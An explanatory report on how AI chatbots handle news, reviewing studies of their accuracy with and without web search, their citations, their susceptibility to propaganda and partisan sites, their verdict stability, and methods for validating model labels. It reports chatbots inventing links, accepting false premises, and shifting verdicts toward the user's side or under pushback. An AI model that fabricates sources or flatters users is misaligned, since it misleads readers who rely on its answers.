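A chatbot without web search writes references the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely fragments of text, so it can cite a believable headline under a real reporter's name even if the article doesn't exist. It also has no information about events after its training. With search on, software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's prompt. The links are then more likely to be real, and the typical errors are choosing a poor page or misreporting a good one.

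Chatbots are much more accurate about recent news when they can search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's North American news. The chatbots got 89 to 97 percent right with search and 51 to 61 percent without it. Guessing would give 20 percent.

Without search, chatbots often give no source. In February and March 2026, researchers at McGill University asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about 2,267 Canadian news stories for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026). When the models answered from training data, 82 percent of the answers had no attribution. In tests with search on, 52 percent of answers contained a link to a Canadian site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When the prompt asked for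 the outlet's name, between 74 and 97 percent gave one, so readers can get much better attribution by asking for it.

Search can also bring falsehoods into an answer. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and sells reliability ratings of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on claims from its own database. In August 2025 it found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). TIME connected the rise with the spread of web search, but the chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer. They declined 31 percent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Of the questions they answered in 2024, they got 26 percent wrong (18 out of every 69). If the questions they refused were no harder than the rest, the end of refusals explains about half of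 the increase.

### Can chatbots recognise a false news story?

A later test of false claims, which NewsGuard ran with the American public radio network NPR, had more encouraging results. In July 2026 they put 30 questions about 15 false stories to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread the stories since December 2025, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Each story had one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

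The chatbots debunked falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or its sourcing at some point, and reached the right conclusion.

The other quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites had spread. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

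NPR also checked how often each tool left a falsehood completely unchallenged. Chatbots left one unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR judged search results leniently. A results page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, and a user would still have had to find that link. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

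Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links. Google is right that people seldom ask about Kremlin stories, so the test can't estimate how often ordinary users get a false answer. It is still a reasonable guide for someone who wants to check a dubious story.

The improvement on 2025 is probably real, especially as NPR counted muddled answers as failures, but the two tests used different chatbots and different claims. NewsGuard had also investigated all 15 stories in advance, and chatbots can often debunk a claim more easily when someone has already published the facts. A lot of local news has many dubious sources and few reliable ones, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often on such subjects.

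### Questions about the day's news

Readers need ordinary details checked more often than propaganda. For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the day's top articles from six BBC services: North American, Arabic, French-language African, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in the articles, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. Six chatbots answered the questions with search on, typically within 24 hours of the articles' publication.

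The team also changed a detail in some of the North American questions to give them a false premise, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". Four of the chatbots took this harder test.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right | False-premise questions right | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
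| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The ordinary scores are impressive because the events happened after the models were trained. But readers don't give the models a list of possible answers. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions both ways, and accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with answer options to about 71 percent without them.

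Most of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find the right page. A panel of three models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 percent, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33 percent, it had found a page on the same topic with different details. Only 3 percent came from misreading the correct source.

Some of these errors are questionable, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the BBC article. One article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, so a chatbot that gave the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres was marked wrong. A Hindi article put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language reports put them at 10 to 12 percent. A chatbot that answered from the English reports did not match the article but may have been at least as accurate.

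All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap arose because the Hindi articles covered more local subjects. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English-language results. Even so, a Hindi speaker who asks whether a local story is accurate may get an answer based on a foreign summary of a related story.

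The false-premise results matter more for judging news, because readers often misremember what they have read. One altered question was about six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, when the article described the nine people who died. All five specific answers listed nine people, so none could be right. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64 percent of these questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually noticed that something was wrong but often chose one of the specific answers anyway. That would be less harmful in a conversation than the score suggests, since the user might see the warning.

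The scoring is harsh in places. Another altered question credited a real figure, 53 percent, to the Heritage Foundation rather than the organisation that calculated it. A chatbot that answered "53 percent" gave the right number but accepted the wrong source. Each chatbot was also asked only 100 false-premise questions, all in English and all deliberately misleading, so GPT-5's score of 19 percent doesn't mean that it would miss four in five ordinary mistakes.

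### Breaking news

Even same-day questions don't fully test how chatbots handle breaking news. In the first hours of an event, witnesses contradict one another and officials revise their figures. Suzgun and colleagues used the BBC's article as the answer key, so a chatbot that repeated an early BBC mistake would have scored a point. The BBC is also a prominent, well-indexed source, though some AI companies may be unable to use it because it restricts automated copying.

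The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that chatbots often have trouble with breaking stories because little information is available online. This fits Wack's findings and the large share of errors in which a chatbot found nothing useful. A better test would ask the same question every hour after an event and score the answers against what investigators eventually established, but few or no published studies appear to have done this. Until one does, chatbots deserve much less trust on stories that are an hour old than on those from last week.

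### Do the links support the answers?

A model can answer correctly but cite a bad source. One of the largest tests of both accuracy and sourcing is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were realistic, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether each answer distinguished opinion from fact.

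Journalists who tested AI assistants found a significant problem in 45 percent of answers about news. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* adds that 81 percent had some problem, and that the journalists tested the free versions of the products.

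Gemini raised the average for the four assistants. According to the press release from EBU (2025), 76 percent of its answers had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged around 35 percent. Eight months later, two newer Gemini models were among the three most accurate chatbots on the BBC questions. Gemini may have improved a great deal in between, but the two tests also measured different things, and an assistant can give the right date without citing a source for it.

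According to DW (2025), the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. This makes the ranking of assistants fairer, but it can't correct for graders who were strict with all of them. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they compete with chatbots for audiences. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for new rules on AI companies (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

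The clearest figures for invented links come from an older test. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The error rate was 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

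More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken links. Across 200 prompts, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. CJR doesn't separate invented addresses from broken ones, so Grok 3 invented at most 154. All eight tools had live search, so web access alone does not stop a model from writing false links.

Dead links may now be a smaller problem than live links that don't support the answer. NPR describes a recent paper from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. The cited sources didn't support about one in nine of the factual claims, though only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated. An unsupported claim can still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the cited link.

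How often a model cites links is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In the study of BBC questions, GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8 percent of answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7 percent and ranked third.

### Partisan sites that look like local papers

A working link that supports every word of an answer can still come from one side's campaign. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots answered questions about the American midterm elections. The questions involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site of this kind, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

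| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 answers and Grok in 7. That difference is probably real, but only four answers separate Copilot from Meta AI. Because NewsGuard's questions involved particular sites, 48.2 percent is not an estimate of the rate for election questions in general.

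Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2 percent, which means no answer cited both kinds. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and readers who worry about partisan sources are likely customers. That's a reason to check the finding rather than dismiss it. NPR found something similar in its own test a month later.

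NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. In 19 responses, about half of the total, ChatGPT cited a network of sites that look like local news and promote Democratic candidates. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a case in which NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories the *Beacon* had published were about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

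ChatGPT said that McCann had the most detailed published plan. That may well be true, but a voter would still want to know that the source wrote only about McCann. Huo (2026) reports for NPR, in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so the failure isn't inevitable.

Mujahid and colleagues found that models can classify the political lean of well-known outlets quite accurately. But a site that appeared a few months before an election may be too new for any model to have learned about. A chatbot would have to look up who owns it, and sites like the *Beacon* hide their owners.

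### Why the error rates differ so much

Forum AI, a company whose chief executive used to run news partnerships at Meta, published the most negative results of 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90 percent of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error.

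The studies count different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the best chatbots' 95 percent accuracy on same-day questions.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | One wrong multiple-choice answer | 4% to 31%, by chatbot |
| Washington University, as NPR describes it | One claim without support in the cited sources | about 11% |
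| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | A false story not clearly debunked | about 25% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an election answer | nearly 36% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | At least one significant problem in an answer | 45% |
| Tow Center, 2025 | An article wrongly identified | over 60% |

An answer with many claims has many chances to be wrong. If each claim is false with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability

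$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4 percent of the BBC questions wrong. If a chatbot got the same share of its claims wrong, and its errors were independent, 36 percent of its ten-claim answers would contain at least one error, which is about the rate Forum AI found. The match is partly luck, because real errors cluster and real answers vary in length. But a chatbot can get about 95 percent of its claims right and still make an error in a third of its answers.

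The same arithmetic may explain what Forum AI called one of its "sharpest findings". The Star reports that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. These answers are probably longer and more detailed, and if so, they could contain more errors in total while being no less reliable per sentence.

Accuracy also depends on how difficult the task is. The Tow Center's task was unusual, and some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that election questions are hard because rules and deadlines vary between states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with every election.

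Companies can also change their consumer products between tests. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between the two rounds of a study of election answers, Google replaced its AI summaries with plain links for election searches in its browser's private mode. The study by Suzgun and colleagues used the versions that companies sell to programmers, with search on, while the EBU tested free apps. Free users may get a smaller model or a chatbot that doesn't search unless they ask.

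The fairest test is to compare models with people, and the result seems to depend on the task. Suzgun and colleagues wanted to put their questions to human readers but couldn't arrange it quickly enough. People would clearly have beaten chatbots on the Tow Center's task in 2025, because the researchers had chosen excerpts that led to the original article within the first three Google results. The comparison favours chatbots on false stories, though only according to an experienced teacher's guess. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students debunked three-quarters of such claims with a search engine "would be ecstatic". Professional fact-checkers also sometimes give the same claim different ratings.

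### When the evidence for an omission is bad

These errors are especially damaging when a chatbot judges framing, because a claim that an article omitted key context depends on that context being true. Suppose the chatbot says the deficit story left out the closure of two branches. The reader can check that the story doesn't mention any closures, but has to rely on the chatbot's source to know whether there were any. If that source describes a different city's budget, the story left out nothing, and the chatbot has wrongly accused a reporter of slanting the news.

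A wrong date can do the same damage. If the council announced the closures on Thursday, a story from Tuesday night couldn't have included them. The chatbot's criticism of the reporter would be unfounded, even though its fact and source were correct.

Failing to find a source leads to the opposite mistake. A chatbot that never finds the closures story may tell the reader that the deficit story is complete. As with the omission itself, the reader has no false sentence or broken link to notice. A chatbot that lacks evidence should therefore say that it found no other coverage, which is a much weaker claim than "nothing important is missing".

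Partisan sources can distort a model's judgement even when all their facts are correct. A site that campaigns against the cut will report the closures and the stadium subsidy accurately but say little about the deficit. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in three times as many answers as right-leaning ones. If a chatbot's search results on the library vote had the same imbalance, it would find far more missing from the deficit story than from the closures story. Even if the model weighed every page it read fairly, it could still miss the fall in library visits.

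## How stable are the judgements, and how can they be checked?

A chatbot's verdict on a news story can change when someone repeats the question, rewords it or switches to a newer model. A stable verdict can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 three times on a task about political advertising and got nearly identical but mediocre F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

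A model's accuracy can also stay the same from run to run while individual labels change. Two runs that each mislabel 100 headlines in the same set have the same accuracy, even if they mislabel different ones. That matters little to a researcher who only wants a total, but a reader who asks about one of those headlines could get a different answer from each run.

Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer helps only if the model is usually right about that text. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, the majority of three runs will be right 78 percent of the time. If it answers correctly 30 percent of the time, the majority will be right 22 percent of the time, so repetition makes the wrong answer look more certain.

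### Runs, wordings, versions and languages

Models usually pick each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the likeliest fragment, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when two fragments are almost equally likely. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which had models compare companies' business models, reports a range of 24 percentage points that persisted at a temperature of zero. By contrast, GPT-4o's scores for political lean in the Media Bias Detector correlated at 0.99 between runs. The variation in verdicts therefore has to be measured for each task.

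Rewording a prompt often changes a model's judgements more than repeating the same prompt does. In the gun-violence test, a new wording cut GPT-4's F1 score for spotting framed headlines from 65 to 47. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested two models with prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning, and reports a spread of over 40 percent in how often pairs of prompts produced the same label.

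Judgements can also change when the model version changes, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that models sold under names ending in "latest" update silently. They also describe an experiment by Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. The language models' labels varied more between rounds than the crowd workers' did, except for those from a copy of Llama that the team ran on its own hardware. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the experiment compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might have varied more.

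Newer versions of a model aren't always more stable. In Huang and Zhang's pushback test, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answers to match opposing opinions far more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The evidence on whether judgements stay the same across languages is weaker. Chatbots did worse on news questions in Hindi than in five other languages, and systems for spotting subjective sentences did far better in German than in Greek. But both comparisons used different texts for each language, so they don't show whether a model would judge the closures story differently in Greek. To find out, a researcher would have to translate one article into several languages, have native speakers check that the loaded words stayed equally loaded, and compare the model's verdicts.

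### When the choice of model decides the result

Small changes in labels can reverse the conclusion of a study that depends on them. A researcher might ask whether left-leaning newspapers present budget cuts as unfair more often than right-leaning ones do. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often models' labels would give such a researcher the wrong answer. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each result with the one from human labels.

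A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 percent of the time. The smallest did so about 50 percent of the time, barely better than the 53 percent from assigning labels at random.

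| Labels from | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |

The risk ranged from as low as 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models on political ideology, factuality and frames, which are close to what newspaper readers ask about. High accuracy didn't guarantee a sound conclusion. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

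A dishonest researcher could do much more damage. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70 percent. Anyone who wants to show that a newspaper is biased can therefore try models until one gives that result, then publish only that result. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

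These error rates may overstate the danger for a study done today. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4o, and answers were limited to 20 tokens (fragments of text), which left no room for step-by-step reasoning. An error can also mean that two results fell just on either side of the usual threshold for significance, but errors remained common even for results far from it. The tasks were also easier than most real ones in one respect, because the team removed texts on which the human coders had disagreed.

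Prompt wording explained less than 1 percent of the predictable variation in errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large effects of rewording found elsewhere, because the analysis could predict only about 15 percent of the variation and had already accounted for each prompt's accuracy. A careful prompt can't make a conclusion safe by itself, but a bad one can still ruin the labels.

### What agreement between models is worth

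Asking several chatbots the same question is a useful check only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. A unanimous answer is right more than 98 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single model, if their mistakes are always the same.

Different language models make some of the same mistakes. They learned from overlapping text, and developers train them in similar ways. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took the texts that at least one of two models got wrong and counted how many both got wrong. On average, both were wrong on 52 percent of these texts when judging incivility in politicians' tweets, and on 63 percent in a task about threats. If the models' mistakes were independent, the figure would have been about 12 or 13 percent.

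Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. Five set-ups of large models all misjudged the same 298 tweets. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels for the task, got 182 of those right, but the other five would have outvoted it each time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice questions about law. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

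Better models won't necessarily solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Choosing models that differ from one another seems to help. Among the combinations of judges that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested, a mix of leading commercial models and models with downloadable weights gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority vote.

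Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most about the texts that also divided people, and they suggest sending those texts to human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion, but they compared whole tasks. Many of those tasks had perfect human agreement because the disputed texts had been removed, so agreement varied little from task to task. Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within a task, which is closer to a reader's situation. If three chatbots disagree about the closures story, the most likely reason is that the question is hard or vague.

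### Who labelled the French headlines?

Language models supplied nearly all the labels behind the results of two large studies of French news by Sobhy. *Conflict or Strategy?* (August 2026) compared headlines about the radical-left party La France insoumise and the radical-right Rassemblement National. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (September 2026) measured loaded wording across the French press.

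| | *Conflict or Strategy?* | *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines analysed | 28,592 | 902,111 |
| Source of the labels | Majority vote of three models | Small classifiers trained on 10,000 headlines that three models had labelled |
| Work by people | Two people coded 400 headlines as a check | One person settled 642 disputes about story type; two others coded 499 headlines as a check |

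The August study used GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2. Some labels described behaviour, such as whether a headline showed open conflict or presented politics as an electoral game. Others were moral, such as whether a headline presented the party as a normal democratic participant or as deviant and dangerous. Two people coded 400 headlines without seeing the models' answers, then settled their disagreements.

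| Label | All three models agreed | People matched unanimous labels | People matched two-to-one labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 85.5% | 94.2% | 69.0% |
| Electoral strategy | 79.6% | 96.3% | 73.1% |
| Party's role, such as attacker or target | 68.7% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| Legitimacy | 53.4% | 92.7% | 60.1% |

Unanimous labels usually matched human judgements, even for legitimacy, but two-to-one labels did so much less often. The models gave three different answers about legitimacy on 16 headlines, and people agreed with the final label on only five of those.

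The contrast between behavioural and moral labels is smaller than the first column suggests. Only about 12 percent of the headlines had a conflict frame, so three models that assigned the label at random at that rate would all agree about 69 percent of the time. Chance agreement is about 27 percent for strategy and 13 percent for legitimacy, which has three possible answers. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, unanimity is roughly 0.53 for conflict, 0.72 for strategy and 0.46 for legitimacy. Strategy is clearly the most stable, and conflict is only slightly more stable than legitimacy.

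Sobhy's main finding holds for each model separately. Headlines about La France insoumise used a conflict frame more often than those about Rassemblement National (13.8 percent against 8.7) and a strategic frame less often. The result for legitimacy depends on the model. In the labels from two of the three models, headlines delegitimised Rassemblement National more, but Mistral's labels showed practically no difference. A study that used only Mistral would have reported that the press treated the two parties' legitimacy alike.

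In the September study, the models labelled too many headlines as framed. They identified 86 percent of the headlines that people had marked as presenting something as a threat, but people agreed with only 42 percent of the models' threat labels. For loaded vocabulary, the figures were 95 and 64 percent. Sobhy set stricter thresholds for the classifiers to reduce this overlabelling, but still advises treating the totals as upper limits.

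The same study contains an unusually clear sign of shared error among models. On loaded vocabulary, the average kappa was 0.65 between pairs of models, 0.54 between the two people, and 0.47 between a model and a person. The models' higher agreement with each other doesn't show that they are more reliable than people, because they may share a broader idea of what counts as loaded.

French may have been part of the difficulty. Sobhy tested Mistral Small 3.2 as a French-specific alternative, but it agreed with people less than the three-model vote did on all five wording labels.

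### Safeguards for a single article

Readers can take several simple precautions without running a study. Researchers have tested some of them, though rarely on verdicts about news articles.

| Safeguard | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Hide the outlet and author | Tested on short statements and party manifestos |
| Leave out the user's own view | Tested on opinions about news items and on survey questions |
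| Show the model a blinded answer | Tested on personal disputes and decisions about people |
| Ask for quoted passages | Plausible; little direct evidence that it improves verdicts |
| Ask the four questions separately | Mixed results from related tasks |
| Supply several articles on the same event | Plausible; some support from related tasks |
| Swap the parties and ask again | Well tested as a way to detect bias, not to remove it |

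Hiding the source guards against the effects of source cues that Germani and Spitale found, but names in the text are harder to remove. When Sobhy masked names in the September study, 5 to 11 percent of the classifiers' labels changed, depending on the label. Masking "Republicans" in an article about a council vote may also remove information the model needs to judge the article's lean.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is much less effective. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about washing up. Each prompt contained both people's accounts and asked which side was right. For each dispute, the researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled "my side". In GPT-4.1, the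 label shifted the odds enough to turn 100 to 1 against a person's case into slightly better than 100 to 1 in its favour. Telling the model not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the user.

Christian and Mazor then tried self-blinding. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, got a verdict from a fresh copy of the model, and showed that verdict to the copy that had been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded verdict in 79 percent of cases, more often when it favoured the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). Self-blinding reduced the bias far more than any instruction had, but didn't eliminate it. The models also rarely consulted a blinded copy unprompted in these disputes, so someone has to set it up.

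A reader can get the same protection more simply by using the blinded answer itself, which means pasting the article, without the byline or any comment, into a new conversation with the chatbot's memory of earlier chats switched off. The new conversation matters, as another experiment showed with decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers put a version without race or gender into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that. The average bias between groups disappeared, but individual answers ended up further from the truly blinded ones than they were without any instruction.

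Asking a model to quote the passages behind its verdict lets a reader check whether the words are in the article and whether they support the verdict. It may not make the verdict more accurate, because a model can find a sentence to support almost any reading, and a quoted passage can't show what the article left out.

For omissions, the natural remedy is a second article on the same event, preferably one whose writer doesn't share the first writer's sympathies.

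The case for separating the four jobs (form, truth, framing and lean) rests mostly on logic, and results from similar methods conflict. Narrower questions improved Mujahid and colleagues' results on outlets' factuality but did little for Kunjar and colleagues' results on frames. Separate answers at least let the reader see which job the chatbot has skipped.

In a mirrored test, the reader swaps the two parties throughout an article and asks again in a new conversation. Christian and Mazor applied the same principle to disputes, keeping the two accounts the same and swapping the labels. One pair of answers proves little, because even an unbiased model that calls a borderline story slanted half the time will give different verdicts in half of all such pairs. The reader needs perhaps ten runs of each version, and should look for a difference between the versions that is larger than the variation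 within each.

### Correcting a total with a validation sample

Someone who has labelled hundreds of headlines has a better option, which is to have people label a random part of them and measure the model's errors. Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 headlines as framed. The people's labels show that it catches 80 percent of framed headlines and correctly clears 85 percent of unframed ones, so it wrongly flags the other 15 percent. If $t$ is the true share of framed headlines, then

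$$0.30 = 0.80\,t + 0.15\,(1 - t)$$

$$t = \frac{0.30 - 0.15}{0.80 - 0.15} = \frac{0.15}{0.65} \approx 0.23$$

About 231 headlines are framed, not 300. The model found about 185 of them, missed 46 and wrongly flagged 115 others.

This corrects the total because the average size of the errors is known, but it doesn't identify the 115 headlines that the model wrongly flagged. Each flagged headline still has only a 62 percent chance of being framed. A newspaper editor who objects to one flag can learn from the corrected total only that the objection is quite likely to be justified.

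The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. If the model wrongly flags 25 percent of one paper's unframed headlines and 5 percent of another's, a single correction could produce a good overall total and a false difference between the papers. Design-based methods deal with this by using the known probability that a person checked each text. In design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, the corrected label for text $i$ is, in its simplest form,

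$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's label, $y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of that check. The researcher then uses the corrected labels in the analysis in place of the model's.

Suppose people check a random 200 of the 1,000 headlines, so $\pi_i$ is 0.2. If they find 23 false flags and 9 misses, the average correction is (9 − 23)/200, or −7 percentage points, which again lowers the estimate from 30 percent to 23 percent. A checked headline that the model wrongly flagged gets a corrected label of 1 − 5 = −4, because it represents about four unchecked headlines as well as itself. That number is meaningless as a verdict on one headline, but the corrected labels add up to the right total on average.

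The model's labels add little precision here. With them, the 95 percent margin of error around the 23 percent estimate is about 4.9 points either way, compared with about 5.2 points using the 200 human labels alone. Weighting the model's labels optimally would narrow the margin to about 4.2 points. A more accurate model would help more, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose combining several models to improve accuracy.

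Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong. Both greatly reduced false findings, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the expected 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But the wider margins of error raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included a model, though about 20 percent of the conclusions were still wrong. When people could label only a few texts, adding labels from a strong model reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion.

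## Do people judge news better with a model's help?

A model's accuracy doesn't by itself determine its effect on readers, who can ignore a correct verdict or accept a wrong one because the explanation is fluent. In most of the experiments so far, people followed a chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong, and they judged news better only when it was usually right. Most of these experiments used headlines that were either true or false, because lean and framing are much harder to score.

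### The experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it tested an early chatbot that couldn't search the web. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks written by people, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

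The team measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, and had almost no effect when they were optional.

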